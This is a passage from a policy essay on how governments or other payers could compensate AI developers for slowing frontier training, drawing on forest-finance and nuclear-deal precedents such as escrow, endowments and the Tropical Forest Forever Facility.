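However, a payer does not have to match what the firms invest, because a laboratory that pauses training can still use its data centres to serve customers. In Gan's model, the first month of an equal slowdown costs three laboratories a total of $7.5 billion. If later months cost no more, $60 billion would cover eight months. A group of worried states could afford that, although their voters might object to compensating some of the world's richest shareholders.

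Shareholders of even a wealthy company should accept $30 billion for giving up something worth $27.5 billion. The US government would be harder to persuade with money. It spends about $7 trillion a year, so a payment of $60 billion would be less than 1% of its budget, and the money would not make officials who fear losing a race with China feel safer.

### What a poorer payer could offer

Access to the European Union's 450 million consumers is valuable to AI companies. Meta, for example, earns nearly a quarter of its revenue in Europe. But Meta already sells there, so offering it continued access in return for restraint would be a threat. Governments could instead approve new products faster or open public contracts to firms that accept the limit. Both would cost little, although faster approval could weaken other protections.

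Some countries could offer energy. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses about 8.8 million megawatt-hours, so a discount of $20 per megawatt-hour would save its owner about $175 million a year, a small saving on a site that costs tens of billions of dollars to build. An early connection to the grid would be worth more, since developers often wait years for one. But the payer would be adding computing power to an industry it wants to slow down. It could limit the damage by allowing the site only to run existing models, and by cutting the power if the agreement is broken.

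The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea make machines, chips and materials that American AI companies cannot easily replace. They could promise reliable or faster deliveries in return for restraint, or threaten delays. However, they depend on the United States for defence, and their companies depend on American customers and technology. In 2023 Washington persuaded the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China. Those governments would probably find it much harder to put similar pressure on Washington.

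A payer that develops frontier AI can offer to slow its own development instead of paying money. The payee then has less reason to fear default, because each side restrains itself day by day and can stop when it sees the other stop. Neither has to trust a promise to pay years later. Anthropic could offer this to Meta, if competition law allowed it, and China could offer it to the United States. Most middle powers have no frontier developer to slow down. They could promise not to host companies that are escaping limits elsewhere, but a government that sees little danger in AI would give up very little for that promise.

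### An unpaid instalment in Indonesia

Even a rich and willing payer may not pay on time. In 2010 Norway promised Indonesia up to $1 billion for reducing deforestation. Nine years later, the two governments agreed that Indonesia had earned its first payment for results, $56 million for preventing 11.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions at $5 a tonne.

Norway had still not paid by September 2021, and Indonesia ended the agreement. Norway replied that they were still discussing how to transfer the money through Indonesia's new environment fund. The two countries signed a new agreement in 2022, and Norway then paid the $56 million. Indonesia had waited about five years to be paid for reductions it achieved in 2016–2017.

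Norway could easily afford the sum, and there is no sign that it meant to cheat, but a dispute about procedure still delayed the payment. A reluctant Congress delayed the oil shipments to North Korea in much the same way. Indonesia kept its ban on new permits to clear certain forests, which it had made permanent in 2019, so the late payment apparently did little harm to that policy. An unpaid AI developer would be more likely to resume work, because it would lose ground to rivals while it waited.

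### Promises that have to outlast a government

A change of government can end a payment. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, which were to last ten years or more, in return for relief from sanctions. Less than three years and one American election later, in May 2018, President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and restored American sanctions, although international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran lost much of its sanctions relief and began to exceed the limits the following year.

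Harstad (2025), in *Improving Tropical Forest Financing*, points out that elections in the payee's country matter too. Leaders who may soon lose office care less about money that will go to their successors. Suppose a government has been promised 20 units after two elections and has an even chance of winning each. If its leaders care only about money they will control, the promise is worth 5 units to them.

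Harstad would instead lend the money at the start and demand repayment only if deforestation exceeds a set rate, such as 0.1% or 0.2% a year. Today's leaders would get the money, and their successors would have a reason to protect the forest. He estimates from his model that such loans would cost only 20–32% as much as grants for the same amount of conservation. Uruguay issued a bond on similar principles in 2022, but its interest rate changes by only 0.15 percentage points for each target, or $1.5 million a year on every $1 billion borrowed. That is unlikely to affect a government's decisions.

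A loan of this kind might suit a poorer state that promises to regulate AI developers. It would do less to restrain a leading laboratory, which could resume work, win the market and repay the loan from its profits. To deter this, the repayment would have to be larger than the gain from breaking the agreement, and the lender might be unable to collect it from a developer that had succeeded.

Some payers keep paying for a long time. Norway has paid to protect tropical forests since 2008, under governments of the left and the right. It stopped donating to Brazil's Amazon Fund in 2019 but later resumed. According to TNOnline's *Noruega anuncia aporte de R$ 350 milhões ao Fundo Amazônia*, Norway announced another 350 million reais in November 2026, after annual deforestation in the Amazon fell to 3,335 square kilometres, the lowest since 1988. Norway's record would make it a more believable payer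 than a country that had never kept such a promise.

### Putting the money out of the payer's reach

A payer can reassure the payee by putting the money in escrow before the restraint begins. A bank or other third party holds it and releases it when inspectors confirm that the payee has complied. Neither side can take the money early. Escrow can also be cheap. A government that borrows $20 billion at 4.5% and earns 4% on the account pays a net $100 million a year.

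The payee still has to trust the country where the account is. In September 2023 the United States allowed $6 billion of Iranian oil money to move from South Korea to Qatar, where Iran could draw on it for food and medicine. A month later, after Hamas attacked Israel, the United States and Qatar agreed to withhold the money. A Chinese payee would want an account beyond the reach of American sanctions. That would be hard to arrange in dollars, because large dollar payments usually pass through American banks.

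Several payers can also contribute to a common fund before it promises any payments. This deals with both free-riding and the risk of default, because the payee can see that the money is there. The ozone fund works partly this way, but its members renegotiate their contributions every three years. A fund may also be slow to spend what it holds, as happened with much of Norway's money for Guyana.

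### An endowment for standing forests

Brazil launched the Tropical Forest Forever Facility in November 2025 to try to make payments to forest countries permanent. Governments and charities provide its first layer of capital, mostly as cheap loans, and private investors are meant to lend more by buying bonds. The facility will invest the total and give forest countries part of the return. According to Regnskogfondet (2025), a Norwegian rainforest charity, the plan assumes a 7.6% return, of which 4.9 percentage points go to investors and sponsors.

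The remaining 2.7% would be about $3.4 billion a year on the original target of $125 billion. Organisers now propose to start with $50 billion, according to Carbon Brief's *Forest funding pledges fall short* (2026). That would yield about $1.35 billion a year.

The Tropical Forest Forever Facility can pay a country up to $4 a year for each hectare of standing forest if the country loses less than 0.5% of its forest a year. It deducts $400 for each hectare lost, or $800 at higher rates of loss, according to SWP's *The Tropical Forest Forever Facility and Its Role in International Forest Finance* (2026). A country with 10 million hectares that lost 10,000 of them would receive $36 million instead of $40 million. But payments cannot fall below zero, so Harstad argues that if a government is willing to give them up, the scheme does nothing to deter it from clearing as much forest as it likes.

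Once the facility has its capital, forest countries will depend on financial markets rather than on yearly decisions by foreign parliaments. If the return on $50 billion fell from 7.6% to 6%, the money available to them would fall from $1.35 billion to $550 million, and at 4.9% there would be none. Running costs, debts and reserves also come before forest payments, according to the Finance for Biodiversity Foundation's *Inside the TFFF* (2026). Regnskogfondet notes that if returns fall, forest countries lose money first, then sponsors, and bondholders last.

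The facility has also had trouble raising its capital. By November 2026 it had pledges of $7.8 billion, $2.2 billion short of its target for the year. Norway's conditions make the gap larger. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Climate and Environment's *Q&A Tropical Forest Forever Facility (TFFF)* (2026), Norway will lend up to $3 billion, but only if sponsors raise at least $10 billion by the end of 2026 and its own share is no more than 20%. At $10 billion, Norway would lend at most $2 billion, so the other sponsors would have to provide $8 billion. They have pledged about $4.8 billion, which is $3.2 billion too little.

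Norway's conditions discourage free-riding, because other sponsors know that if they hold back, the facility could lose Norway's money too. But conditional pledges can also stall. Carbon Brief reports that Indonesia will invest its promised $1 billion once Brazil moves forward with its own contribution. China supported the facility but was not expected to commit money, according to The Star's *China joins support for Brazil’s Forest Fund but delays financial commitment* (2025).

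Political changes could still disrupt payments to forest countries until the capital arrives. Norway's parliament must approve its loan, which the government would pay out in stages until 2035, a period that includes at least two more elections. Human Rights Watch's *Hope for World's Forests and Their Defenders at COP31* (2026) says the facility plans its first payments to forest countries for 2027. But Norway's prime minister has acknowledged that the money will take some time to arrive, according to Carbon Brief.

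### What could an endowment buy in AI?

An endowment would be a poor way to pay for a large delay. At the facility's margin of 2.7%, producing $10 billion a year would take about $370 billion of capital. The cost of holding back could also rise much faster than the endowment's income, leaving the payee with less and less reason to comply. For a six-month pause, the payer could put the whole sum in escrow at the start, so payment would not depend on the next budget or election.

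Endowments are better suited to small costs that continue for years. The team of outside evaluators in the earlier example cost $20 million a year. An endowment of $500 million earning 4% above inflation would pay for that team indefinitely, and $2.5 billion would pay for similar teams at five developers. A few large donors could give that much, and the evaluators would keep their funding even if a worried government lost power or the donors turned to other causes.
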